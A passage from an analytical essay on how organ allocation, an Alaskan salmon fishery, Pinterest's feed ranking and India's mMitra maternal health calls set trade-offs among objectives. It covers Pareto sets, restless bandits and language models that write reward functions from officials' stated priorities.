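Simulation was of little help to the committee in deciding whether to match every kidney's expected lifespan to the patient's, which current policy does only for the top 20% of kidneys and patients. The simulations predicted better results for younger adults, but fewer transplants for patients aged 35 to 50 and more failed transplants among older patients. The committee found no consensus in the community about whether this was desirable and kept the existing rule.

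*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, *Transplantation Direct*, 2025) describes a new algorithm that cut the time needed to simulate one year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The algorithm uses the same simulation model that the OPTN already used, so the speedup did not come from a less detailed model of the waiting list. The researchers simulated 50,000 policies. Simulating one year for each policy, one after another, would have taken about 34 years with the old program and about nine days with the new one.

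From these results, Pivo and colleagues highlight four policies that an optimizer had tuned to balance the objectives differently. They also built an interactive website where committee members could study the simulations and run the optimizer themselves. Offering four policies instead of one gives the committee a real choice. The speed adds to that choice, because a member who dislikes all four can ask for a fifth during the meeting.

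### Organs that skip the list

The project had stopped by the time the kidney paper appeared in September 2025. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, had ordered a pause in new work on continuous distribution from July 1. According to a committee summary (OPTN, 2025), HRSA wanted the network to deal first with allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone without being offered to the patients higher on the list. One committee member objected that the two efforts could proceed side by side and that continuous distribution would ease many of the concerns. The chair described the project as shelved for now.

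The kidney committee's OPTN project list still recorded the pause in November 2025. The workgroup on out-of-sequence allocation was still reporting to the OPTN Board in February 2026, so the condition for resuming work had not been met. Kidney patients remained in the old categories four years after the public had helped weigh the attributes meant to replace those categories.

For lungs, the same concern led HRSA to seek a change in the weights. According to OPTN, HRSA's preliminary analyses in October 2025 found that out-of-sequence allocation had risen when the 2023 policy was introduced. The new score can't be the whole explanation, since the problem also occurred with kidneys, which never moved to continuous distribution. But it could plausibly contribute. If lungs have to travel far and many hospitals decline them, the people placing them may skip down the list before the lungs become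 unusable.

On November 13, the lung committee reviewed simulations in which giving closeness more weight might increase deaths on the waiting list. The chair repeated that the committee would not endorse any policy with that effect, according to the OPTN summary. An HRSA representative replied that the purpose was to comply with federal transplant law and that continuous distribution allowed for later adjustments. Four days later, according to OPTN's record, a member noted that out-of-sequence allocation had recently declined and suggested waiting for more data. The committee voted unanimously against changing the points, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group.

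The OPTN Board approved the change on November 20 as an emergency action, in response to an HRSA directive (OPTN (2026) gives the date). It raised the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% and reduced all the others in proportion, as OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains. Each of the other weights therefore shrank by a factor of 85/90:

| Attribute | From March 2023 | After the change |
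|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biological disadvantages | 15% | 14.2% |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |
| Prior living donor | 5% | 4.7% |

Cutting every other weight by the same proportion can still affect patients unequally. In a February 2026 letter to HRSA and the OPTN, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups cited modeling in which the change raised mortality, particularly among the patients who are hardest to match. They also wrote that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself.

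The trade-off curve from 2021 supports the committee's worry, because simulated deaths rose markedly at weights above 10%. But it doesn't test HRSA's argument, because the simulator assumed that everyone follows the list. If patients at the top were often skipped, a weight of 10% was preventing fewer deaths in practice than in the simulation, and raising it might cause fewer additional deaths than the curve shows. More months of data could have helped to settle this, which is a good argument for the delay that the committee member proposed.

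OPTN rules allowed the Board to hold the public comment period within six months after approving the new weights, which were already in force when people could comment on them. Nearly 350 people have sent objections through a Lung Transplant Foundation website, which offers a template letter that takes one minute. This is evidence of organized opposition, but it is unclear how many of the senders had compared the predicted deaths with HRSA's reasons.

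### Who could use the website

The kidney website was for committee members, and UNOS had the lung dashboard. OPTN committees consist of volunteers, mostly from medicine but with some patients and relatives. This meant a few people with a personal stake could use the optimizer to seek the results they wanted, but the hundreds of others who had taken part in the kidney exercise could not.

Participants in the exercise could only rate one patient profile against another, while committee members could ask what would happen to children, Black patients or people with blood type B, see the predicted result and change their request. The committee could also rule out any policy that made a disparity worse.

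Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that tools like theirs let community groups contribute where their views are most valuable, which is in deciding what outcomes a policy should achieve. That is a good reason to open the tools to more people. The 50,000 simulations are already done, so the main work left for a public version would be explaining it. Users would need to know, for example, that the predictions assume hospitals won't change their behavior, since a precise number of deaths on a screen can look more certain than it is.

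Wider access would not have given the public or the committee power over the final weights. The lung committee's chair had set the condition that deaths on the waiting list must not rise. The optimizer could easily have handled this condition, but the Board was free to adopt weights that might violate it.

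## Choosing from a set of computed policies: an Alaskan fishery and Pinterest

The organ committees had to say what results they wanted before an optimizer could look for suitable weights. Researchers can instead compute many policies first, each with a different trade-off, and let people choose among them. Hayes and colleagues call this the decision support scenario. They recommend it for problems such as managing a reservoir, where it would be difficult to capture every group's preferences beforehand and a local council could choose from the set later. Nobody has to state a weight, but *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that people who select a policy still make a trade-off implicitly.

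### 121 options for Alaskan salmon

In the late 1990s, chum salmon declined sharply in the Arctic-Yukon-Kuskokwim region of Alaska. Commercial fishers wanted revenue, subsistence communities needed the fish for food, and both depended on enough salmon surviving to spawn. *Vismon* (Booshehrian, Möller and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that helps fishery managers choose a policy in this situation.

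The policy consists of two numbers. The escapement target is how many salmon should escape the nets and spawn, and the harvest rate sets how much of the surplus people may catch. If $N_t$ salmon return in year $t$, the target is $E$ and the rate is $h$, the planned catch is roughly

$$h \cdot \max(0,\; N_t - E).$$

With 600,000 returning salmon, a target of 400,000 and a rate of 50%, people may catch 100,000.

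Fisheries scientists combined 11 levels of each of the two numbers, which gave 121 options, and simulated every option 500 times over 100 years. They summarized the results in 12 indicators. For spawning, subsistence catch and commercial catch, they calculated the average, the median, the variation from year to year, and the share of years in which something bad happened, such as a closure of the commercial fishery.

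Before Vismon, the scientists had similar data but examined only a few options, picked by trial and error. Vismon draws a colored map for each indicator, with the two numbers as its axes, so a manager can see all 121 options at once. The maps also show where a small change matters. *Visual tools for understanding multi-dim. parameter spaces* (Sedlmair and Möller, 2014) includes the grid for one indicator. Raising the escapement target from 0 to 100,000 fish moves that indicator from 189 to 358 at one harvest rate and leaves it at 693 at another. Managers can't control a fishery precisely, so they have reason to avoid options whose neighbors give very different results.

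### Limits instead of weights

Managers narrow the options with sliders that set limits on the indicators. In an invented session, Booshehrian and colleagues have a manager set three:

- spawning falls short of its target in at most 50% of years;
- the subsistence catch is in the lowest quarter of its historical range in at most 30% of years;
- the commercial catch averages at least 100,000 fish a year.

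Each limit grays out part of every map. The manager then clicks on a few of the remaining options and compares them in bar charts. After looking at the individual simulations behind the averages, she also requires the commercial catch to exceed 100,000 in 75% of the simulations, which rules out many more options.

Limits could work well in a negotiation. A fishing community would probably find it easier to say how often it could cope with a poor catch than to name a weight. If the groups' limits leave no options, everyone can see that at least one group has to relax its limits. But limits also rule out options that narrowly miss them. They would remove an option with an average commercial catch of 99,000, even if it would spare subsistence fishers many bad years.

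Vismon doesn't automatically remove dominated options, and removing them might not shorten the list much when there are 12 indicators. If the indicators were unrelated, one option would beat another on all of them in only one of every $2^{12}$, or 4,096, comparisons. On average, no more than three or four of the 121 options would be dominated. Dominance is more common when indicators move together, as the average and median catch usually do, but a group with many separate concerns can't rely on it to shorten the list.

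Booshehrian and colleagues write that fisheries policy once followed the principle "we have the data, and we decide", and that the current aim is to include stakeholders in the analysis itself. Vismon met this aim only in part. Sedlmair and Möller describe its goal as moving data-driven decisions from scientists to managers, with stakeholders supplying their interests. Forty scientists and policy makers from the Alaska Department of Fish and Game responded to an early version. According to the abstract of the published paper, *Vismon* (Booshehrian, Möller and colleagues, 2012), several scientists had used the tool to communicate with policy makers, and it was scheduled to be deployed to policy makers in Alaska. Neither account describes fishers using the tool or a real decision made with it.

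### Computing the set

The scientists could simulate every option because there were only 121. A policy that responds to many circumstances has far too many possible versions, so an algorithm has to search for good ones. The usual model for this is the multi-objective Markov decision process,

$$\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle, \qquad \mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d, \quad d \ge 2.$$

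This is an ordinary MDP except that the reward $\mathbf{R}$ has a separate number for each of the $d$ objectives. $T$ stands for the transition probabilities and $\mu$ for the chance of starting in each state.

A simple way to compute a set of policies is to solve the ordinary problem many times:

1. Choose a range of weights, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 for the first of two objectives.
2. For each choice, search for the policy with the highest weighted sum.
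3. Estimate how each policy scores on every objective separately.
4. Compare the policies in pairs and delete any that another one dominates.

A perfect search with positive weights would never return a dominated policy, but learning algorithms often fail to find the best one. Newer methods improve the policies together. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for changes that improve all objectives at once and keeps a set of non-dominated policies throughout training. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a whole set is useful in practice because the preferred trade-off can change. For example, a robot might move fast while it has plenty of energy and carefully when it runs low.

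Weighted sums generally miss some good compromises, such as letting fires burn only in mild weather in the two-fire example. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that other scoring rules can find them. One rule measures how far each policy falls short of the best available score on each objective, as a share of the range of scores on that objective, and picks the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. The mild-weather policy falls short by 0.64 on smoke and 0.45 on ecology. Each extreme policy falls short by 1 on one of the two, so the rule picks the mild-weather policy.

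Computing the full set gets harder as the number of objectives grows, so ParetoChat generates options one at a time, as a manager asks for them in conversation. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, compared ParetoChat with older interactive methods by having a language model play the manager, so the comparison didn't test how well it would work for real managers.

### Two values and one setting at Pinterest

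On Pinterest, people save images and links, called Pins, to boards. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company uses for its home feed. When someone opens the feed, a ranking model predicts several outcomes for each of about 2,000 candidate Pins, such as whether the person will save the Pin. The feed shows the Pins with the highest weighted sums of these predictions.

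The usual practice was to give everyone the same weights, which staff adjusted through repeated experiments, and a change could take weeks or months. The new system picks weights for each request from a fixed menu. It controls the weights on two outcomes, saves and related-Pin impressions (views of Pins shown as related to another Pin), which together account for almost 90% of the total score. Each weight has seven possible values, so the menu has 49 combinations.

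To learn what the combinations do, the system picks one at random for up to 1.25% of requests. It records whether the person saved at least one Pin and whether they had at least one related-Pin impression. From 14 days of these records, a neural network learns two value functions. $Q_{\text{save}}(s, a)$ is the predicted chance of a save when the system uses combination $a$ for request $s$, and $Q_{\text{rel}}(s, a)$ is the predicted chance of a related-Pin impression. The system then uses the combination

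$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\alpha\, Q_{\text{rel}}(s, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, Q_{\text{save}}(s, a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Staff can change $\alpha$ without any retraining, because it plays no part in learning the value functions.

Suppose that, for one request, the first combination gives a 30% chance of a related-Pin impression and a 10% chance of a save, while the second gives 20% and 14%. The scores are $0.10 + 0.20\alpha$ and $0.14 + 0.06\alpha$, so the system uses the second combination when $\alpha$ is below about 0.29 and the first when it is above. Other requests switch at other values of $\alpha$, so the overall results shift gradually as $\alpha$ rises, whereas the forest policy in the two-fire example changed all at once.

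Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values of $\alpha$ and estimated the results of each from another seven days of random records. For each value, they kept only the requests where the random combination $a_i$ happened to match the one the policy would have used, and averaged the outcomes $r_i$:

$$\hat{V}(\pi_\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\pi_\alpha(s_i) = a_i]\; r_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\pi_\alpha(s_i) = a_i]}.$$

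The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. About one record in 49 matches, so the estimate leaves most of the data unused. It is unbiased because the random choice did not depend on the person. The researchers then removed the dominated policies, plotted the rest by their predicted changes in the two outcomes, and chose three for live tests.

Unlike the fishery or the forest, the Pinterest problem has only one step. The discount factor is 0, so a feed that gets someone to save a pin today counts as a success even if it drives them away next week.

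### Predictions and live results

Each live test ran for two weeks on 1% of home-feed traffic. The table gives changes relative to Pinterest's existing weights. A successful session is one with at least one key positive action.

| $\alpha$ | Saves: predicted | Saves: live | Related-Pin impressions: predicted | Related-Pin impressions: live | Successful sessions: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
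| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The predictions ranked the three policies correctly on both outcomes, which is useful for choosing among them. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live changes, but each was calculated from only three points. The middle policy was predicted to improve both outcomes, but related-Pin impressions didn't rise.

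The errors were larger when the researchers chose a separate $\alpha$ for each of three groups of users. According to the plot, the balanced policy would raise saves by 3.12% for the least active group, but saves fell by 1.42%. The correlation for this group was still 0.929, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together and is unaffected by a constant error.

Regular savers had the same $\alpha$ in all three of these tests. Their saves changed by −0.11% to +0.36%, so differences of almost half a percentage point in this group can apparently arise by chance.

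In a further test, the researchers gave everyone the average of the weights the system had been choosing. Saves fell by 0.24%, compared with a rise of 0.12% under the system itself. Both changes are small, but they suggest that the gains come from fitting the weights to each request rather than from a better average.

### If users or creators had the setting

The "stakeholders" in this system are the company's own decision makers, who choose $\alpha$ according to current business priorities. The plot gives them a clearer choice than they had before. Pinterest's users and the people who make the Pins have no part in choosing.

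Giving each user a slider for $\alpha$ looks technically easy, since the system already accepts different values for different groups. But the slider would only trade off two forms of engagement that the company chose to measure. It would have no setting for a person who wanted to spend less time on the site or see a wider variety of Pins. To offer those options, Pinterest would need another value function, and it would first have to record relevant data, such as whether people later thought a visit had been worthwhile.

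It would also have to change how it picks policies for testing. Zhou and colleagues say they test only policies predicted not to reduce either outcome, although their $\alpha$ of 0.17 broke this rule. The rule would exclude a calmer feed predicted to reduce saves, even if users preferred that feed. The outcomes under the existing weights therefore set a minimum that users never agreed to.

Creators would need a different kind of control from users because showing one creator's Pins more often leaves less space for other creators' Pins, while a user's slider affects only that user's feed. Creators would have to decide together or accept a rule that computes a compromise, and they would need an objective that measures how views are spread among them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a single setting isn't enough for more than two objectives.

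### Similar scores and different behavior

Even with the right objectives, a plot of scores can leave out what people most need to know. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simulated submarine whose two objectives are to find valuable treasure and to find it quickly. The researchers placed treasures on both sides of the starting point, so two policies with nearly the same scores could send the submarine in opposite directions. The Pareto front wouldn't show this difference, which would be crucial if the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country.

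To find such cases automatically, the researchers record 50 runs of each policy. A neural network summarizes each run's sequence of situations and actions as three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. Averaging each number over a policy's runs gives the policy a position in "behavior space", and the researchers check whether policies with similar scores also behave similarly.

One of their measures, trustworthiness, looks at the $k$ policies that behave most like policy $i$ and adds a penalty for any that are not also among its $k$ nearest in scores:

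$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{j \in B_k(i) \setminus O_k(i)} \big(r(i, j) - k\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of policies, $B_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ policies closest to policy $i$ in behavior, and $O_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ policies closest to it in scores. The rank $r(i, j)$ is 1 if $j is the closest policy to $i$ in scores, 2 if it is the next closest, and so on. A second measure, continuity, swaps the roles of behavior and scores. Both measures equal 1 when every policy has the same $k$ closest policies in behavior as in scores. The study uses $k = 2$.

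| Simulation | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasure along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah), 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| One-legged robot (Hopper), 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The one-legged robot's results are averages that could hide exceptions, so Mone and colleagues also plot each pair of neighboring policies by the distance between their scores and the distance between their behaviors. The plot showed several pairs with close scores but very different movements. In one pair, the first policy made aggressive jumps that often made the robot lose its balance, while the second made smaller, more careful movements. For the running robot, the researchers could barely see any difference between the policies they selected.

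The method can find a difference but can't determine whether it matters. Mone and colleagues leave that judgment to people who know what the stakeholders want, but they did not test the method with any such people. The results also depend on the hand-tuned network that summarizes the runs.

### Tracing a trade-off to movements

A person comparing two policies might also want to know which part of the behavior produces the trade-off. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify that part. They run a trained policy, cut its trajectories into overlapping 20-step pieces, and group similar pieces. They then train one copy of the policy on all the pieces and further copies that each leave out one group. If one of these copies is faster but uses more energy than the copy trained on all the pieces, the missing group probably helped to save energy but reduced speed.

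For the running robot, with equal weights on speed and energy saving, the results were:

| Pieces left out | Movement in those pieces | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Group 0 | Small, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Group 1 | Long, fast strides | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Group 2 | Long, fast strides | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Groups 0 and 2 fit the explanation well. The robot ran faster and used more energy without the slow hops in group 0, and it ran slower and used less energy when the strides in group 2 were left out. Group 1 is puzzling, because leaving out its fast strides also made the robot faster. The copy trained on all the pieces scored about 10% lower on speed than the original policy, so imperfect copying may explain some of the smaller changes. With more weight on speed, leaving out any single group made almost no difference.

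Despite these problems, this kind of explanation could help negotiators. If ecologists learned that most of the smoke from their preferred policy came from fires in late summer, which a total for smoke wouldn't show, they could offer to suppress those and keep the rest.

### Showing the runs with the scores

The fishery and Pinterest both have this weakness. None of Vismon's four statistics for a catch depends on the order of the years. Twenty disastrous years in a century could come with four good years between them or all in a row. If the yearly catches were otherwise the same, the average, median, variation and share of bad years would be identical, but a village might survive only the first pattern. At Pinterest, a request that leads to one related-Pin impression counts the same as one that leads to 200, so two policies could have equal scores even if one keeps some people scrolling for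 hours.

People who see only scores may treat such policies as interchangeable, so an interface should also let them open a few typical runs and a few of the worst ones, as MDPvis did with its maps of individual fires. Nobody can watch runs of 160 policies, but the method from Delft and Zurich could pick out the pairs worth comparing. People affected by the chosen policy should see those pairs too, since they may recognize a harm that the designers didn't think to measure.

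## Health calls in India: priorities stated in ordinary language

Fishery managers and Pinterest's staff had to study computed results before choosing a policy. Many officials would find it easier to describe their goals in a sentence. Researchers working with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit for maternal and child health, have used language models to turn such sentences into reward functions.

ARMMAN's mMitra program phones women with recorded health advice from pregnancy until the child is a year old, in the language and time slot they choose (ARMMAN, *mMitra*). *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the international poverty line and about 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can persuade some who drop out to return, but the workers can phone only a small fraction of the women each week.

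### One small decision problem for each mother

The researchers model this as a restless multi-armed bandit, in which each mother is a separate MDP, or "arm". She counts as engaged in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The possible actions are to call her or not. The bandit is restless because her state can change even when nobody calls. The mothers are linked only by the limit on calls. If $a_{i,t}$ is 1 when a worker calls mother $i$ in week $t$ and 0 otherwise, then

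$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,t} \le K \quad \text{every week}.$$

This limit makes the best policy very hard to compute, because calling one mother leaves one fewer call for the others. The usual shortcut is the Whittle index. A mother's index is the subsidy the program would need to receive each time it doesn't call her for calling and not calling to be equally good. Each week the workers call the $K$ mothers with the highest indices.

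For a mother who isn't engaged, the index has a simple form, provided that a call helps her at least as much now as it would if she were engaged. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be her chances of engaging next week with and without a call, $q$ her chance of staying engaged without one, and $m$ the reward for an engaged week. Then

$$W = \frac{\gamma\,(p_1 - p_0)\,m}{1 - \gamma\,(q - p_0)}.$$

The index is high when a call makes a big difference and the effect lasts. In an invented example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a call raises Asha's chance of engaging from 10% to 40%, and she has an 80% chance of staying engaged. For Binita, the figures are 30%, 45% and 70%. If $m$ is 1 for both, their indices are 0.73 and 0.21, so Asha gets the call. Suppose an official asks to "favor Binita's group". Those words don't specify how much to raise the group's reward. Tripling it raises Binita's index only to 0.63, so Asha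 still gets the call, while quadrupling it raises the index to 0.84 and puts Binita first.

ARMMAN began using such a system, called SAHELI, in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. In an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 women, index-based calls reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by only 5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The deployed system assigns a reward of 1 for each engaged mother, so it prioritizes the women a call is most likely to influence, who may not be the ones at greatest medical risk.

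### From a sentence to a line of code

The Decision-Language Model, or DLM, lets an official change that reward. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, describe the following loop:

1. The official types a priority, such as "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution".
2. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the request with a list of recorded features, including age, income, schooling and who owns the phone. It writes candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python.
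3. The system trains a calling policy for each candidate and simulates the results.
4. It calculates what share of all engaged weeks went to each age group, income bracket and so on.
5. The language model picks the candidate whose shares best fit the request, and uses it as an example when writing the next batch.

In one published round, the first candidate counted an engaged week as 7 for mothers aged 31 to 60 and 3 for everyone else. The second counted it as 2.1 for those aged 41 to 60 and 0.1 for everyone else. Mothers aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% of engaged weeks under the first and 31.7% under the second, and the language model chose the second.

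This automates the trial and error that McGregor wanted people to go through. It saves work, but the official may not learn what the request left out, because the language model compares the results. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to monitor the shares and intervene. But shares always add up to 100%, so the experts can't tell from them whether a candidate has reduced engagement overall.

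### A score of 0.93

Behari and colleagues tested DLM only in simulation. They used anonymized data from 7,668 mothers, drew 48 of them for each run, and tried 16 requests with 200 runs each. For every request, they also wrote the reward function they had in mind and kept it from the language model. A policy's score was

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $R$ is a total measured by the researchers' hidden function. Calling at random scores 0, and a policy trained on the hidden function scores 1. The existing reward, which treats all mothers equally, averaged 0.57. DLM averaged 0.87 with its first attempts and 0.93 after revising them, although revision made some results worse.

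These scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the requests, which is debatable. All 16 requests asked for a slight preference, but the hidden functions counted an engaged week as 2.1 for the favored group and 0.1 for everyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One function that DLM wrote for the request about older mothers used 1.2 and 1, which seems much closer to "slightly". An official might have preferred it, but the study did not ask any officials to judge the results.

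For the vaguest request, the language model had to infer which mothers might have technical trouble reaching a phone. The researchers meant women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. In one run, the language model chose a function that counted an engaged week as 6 for a teenager with her own phone and 3 for a 35-year-old who relied on a family phone. The researchers had used only about 6% of the features in DLM's revised functions for this request, yet the average score was 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that DLM may have found other features that correlate with phone ownership. Those features could stop working when the program moves to a new region, which is when officials would want to change their priorities.

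A one-line function is short enough to inspect and dispute, but the reader has to know what the column numbers mean. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the request is to focus on young mothers and the code rewards column 7. The paper lists column 7 as schooling to between the sixth and ninth grades. In the DLM study's list, column 7 was the youngest age group, so the mismatch may be a printing error, but an official reading the code would probably miss it either way.

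### Two priorities in one request

*Balancing Act* studies requests with competing priorities, such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". Verma and colleagues found that DLM sometimes heavily favored one group, and sometimes chose a function that was worse for both groups than another it had already generated.

Their Social Choice Language Model, or SCLM, still uses a language model to write the candidates, 20 for each request. A separate component, the adjudicator, then makes the choice. It scores every candidate $R$ on each part $i$ of the request, usually by simulation, as the relative change from the default reward $R^*$:

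$$\frac{s_i(R) - s_i(R^*)}{s_i(R^*)}.$$

The user selects a welfare rule for combining the scores, such as choosing the candidate with the highest total or the one with the best result for the worse-served group. If one candidate scores 30% and 1% and another scores 12% and 10%, the first has the higher total, but the second does better for the worse-served group.

Keeping this choice outside the language model makes it visible and repeatable. Evidence also suggests that language models make the choice poorly. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 models as allocators and found that most favored total output even when this led to severe inequality, and that social pressure in the prompt easily changed their allocations.

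Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They estimated from program data how mothers behave without calls, but generated the effects of calls artificially because real calls were too rare for reliable estimates. The results are therefore useful for comparing how well the methods choose, but not for predicting what would happen in India. Across 12 two-part requests, SCLM with the highest-total rule raised the two groups' engagement by a combined 21.5%, compared with 6.2% for a version of DLM. The worse-served group gained 2.2% under SCLM and lost 5.3% under that version of DLM.

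These figures depend on what "low" and "high" mean. The researchers counted only the most extreme bracket, such as the very lowest incomes, but their appendix also gives results for broader groups:

| Brackets counted as "low" or "high" | DLM, combined change | SCLM, combined change |
|---|---|---|
| The most extreme one | +6.2% | +21.5% |
| The most extreme two | −0.5% | +10.6% |
| The most extreme three | −8.7% | −3.4% |

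SCLM beats DLM in every row, so the study describes the trends as very similar. But an official who meant the three lowest income brackets would probably be dismayed by the last row, where the favored groups do worse than if nobody had made a request. A single question to the official about which brackets to include might have prevented this.

SCLM also balances the parts of only one user's request. Verma and colleagues write that it could easily handle several users, which is technically plausible. But the highest-total rule counts each part of a request once, so a group could gain influence by splitting its demand in two. For example, "low income" and "little schooling" describe many of the same women, so a user who asks for both gives those women's interests extra weight.

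### Groups that nobody mentioned

With a fixed number of calls, favoring some mothers means calling others less. In one simulation, a request to prioritize low-income mothers reduced engagement among the most educated mothers, whom the request had not mentioned. SCLM users can guard against this by adding a requirement that engagement not shift between the brackets of any unmentioned feature. The adjudicator measures the shift as the amount of engagement that would have to move between brackets to restore the original pattern.

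| Method | Combined change for favored groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| DLM, priorities only | +6.8% | 0.30 |
| DLM, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| SCLM, priorities only | +13.1% | 0.32 |
| SCLM, shifts scored as well | +15.4% | 0.10 |

A written instruction to DLM to avoid shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the gain for the favored groups. Scoring the shifts in SCLM reduced them by about two thirds, and the favored groups also did slightly better.

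Total engagement across the program also fell, by 6.2% under DLM and 5.4% under SCLM, compared with the default reward. When the adjudicator scored total engagement as well, the loss shrank to 3.9%. An official might reasonably accept such a loss to reach poorer women, but should know its size before deciding.

These safeguards cover only the features in the data, and SCLM's tests used age, income and education. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, according to Behari and colleagues. This prevents an official from openly favoring a caste, but no one could tell from the data whether a new priority moved calls away from a particular caste.

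### After DLM and SCLM

Later research has tried to make the translation cheaper or safer. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a small open model to write the reward functions, so that a non-profit wouldn't have to send sensitive data to an outside company or run repeated simulations for each request. Human judgments would have been expensive, so another language model compared pairs of functions ten times each. The training method, DPO-PRO, trusts close verdicts less. If a share $q$ of the verdicts favors one function, the method assumes the least convenient value within

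$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $\rho = 0.1$, a 60% verdict could mean anything from about 45% to 75%. In simulations with ARMMAN's data, the best version trained without added noise earned about 95% of DLM's reward.

When asked to prefer young and elderly mothers, the small model wrote a reward function that also added a bonus for little schooling. As printed, the function gives a mother these bonuses whether or not she listens. The bonuses therefore can't affect her Whittle index, which depends on the difference between listening and not listening, so the function would leave the calls unchanged.

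*VORTEX* (2025) keeps the program's original objective and treats the stated preference as a second one, so that a request can't simply replace the original goal. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, go further and do without a numerical reward for the advice. Working with Ethiopia's health ministry, they use a language model to adjust how many health posts each district should upgrade, following experts' written advice. An algorithm then picks the sites and guarantees a minimum population coverage,

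$$f(S) \ge \left(1 - e^{-\alpha\beta}\right) f(S_{\text{best}}),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, limit how far the advice can pull the choice away from the sites that cover the most people. The floor is 63% of the best possible coverage when both are 1, but only 22% when both are one half. Actual coverage may be much higher, but an official who wants a strong guarantee has to leave little room for the advice.

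*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has a language model compare options against a written goal, and infers the reward function from its answers. This usually worked better than asking the model for the reward function directly, but not in a traffic simulation with a realistic description of one goal. The researchers derived the descriptions from reward functions they already had, so the test did not include people still working out what they wanted.

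None of this appears to have reached ARMMAN's callers. The 2026 review by Verma and colleagues covers the whole SAHELI project, which ended in the summer of 2025, and mentions steering by language only as a line of research. Field trials have continued on other questions. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta et al., 2025) tested an algorithm that learned when to phone about 6,500 participants in Kilkari, another voice-message program. More of them picked up, but the algorithm did not follow anyone's stated priorities.

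### The mothers on the other end of the line

Mothers did not help write the requests in these studies. Behari and colleagues checked with ARMMAN that their 16 requests resembled health experts' goals. The mothers consented to having their data collected, and they keep receiving the recorded messages whatever the reward function. They can also request a live call for free by giving the program a missed call. Behari and colleagues intend DLM only for extra calls set aside for underserved groups, which would protect mothers from losing calls they already get.

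These are real protections, but they don't give mothers a say in who should come first. Officials may know which groups face the greatest medical risk, but a mother knows whether her husband takes the phone to work or the messages come while she is cooking. If the program had asked mothers what keeps them from answering, it would not have needed a language model to infer who was technically challenged.

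ARMMAN could already collect mothers' views on who most needs a call, either through the health workers who talk to them every week or through a chatbot, MaMitra. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) says MaMitra gives women in Maharashtra two-way support during pregnancy and early motherhood. DLM accepts ordinary sentences, so in principle it could use a mother's words as easily as an official's. However, the tests so far have used only English, and most of the women in the sample simulations speak Marathi or Hindi.

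## Rules that compute a compromise between groups' rewards

If mothers, health workers and officials each gave ARMMAN a reward function, the program would still need a single calling policy. It could ask them to negotiate one, or it could adopt a rule that computes a compromise from their rewards. Three rules come up most often. Let $V_i^{\pi}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ to group $i$. Each rule picks the policy that makes one of these numbers as large as possible:

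$$\text{sum: } \sum_i V_i^{\pi} \qquad \text{worst-off: } \min_i V_i^{\pi} \qquad \text{Nash product: } \prod_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

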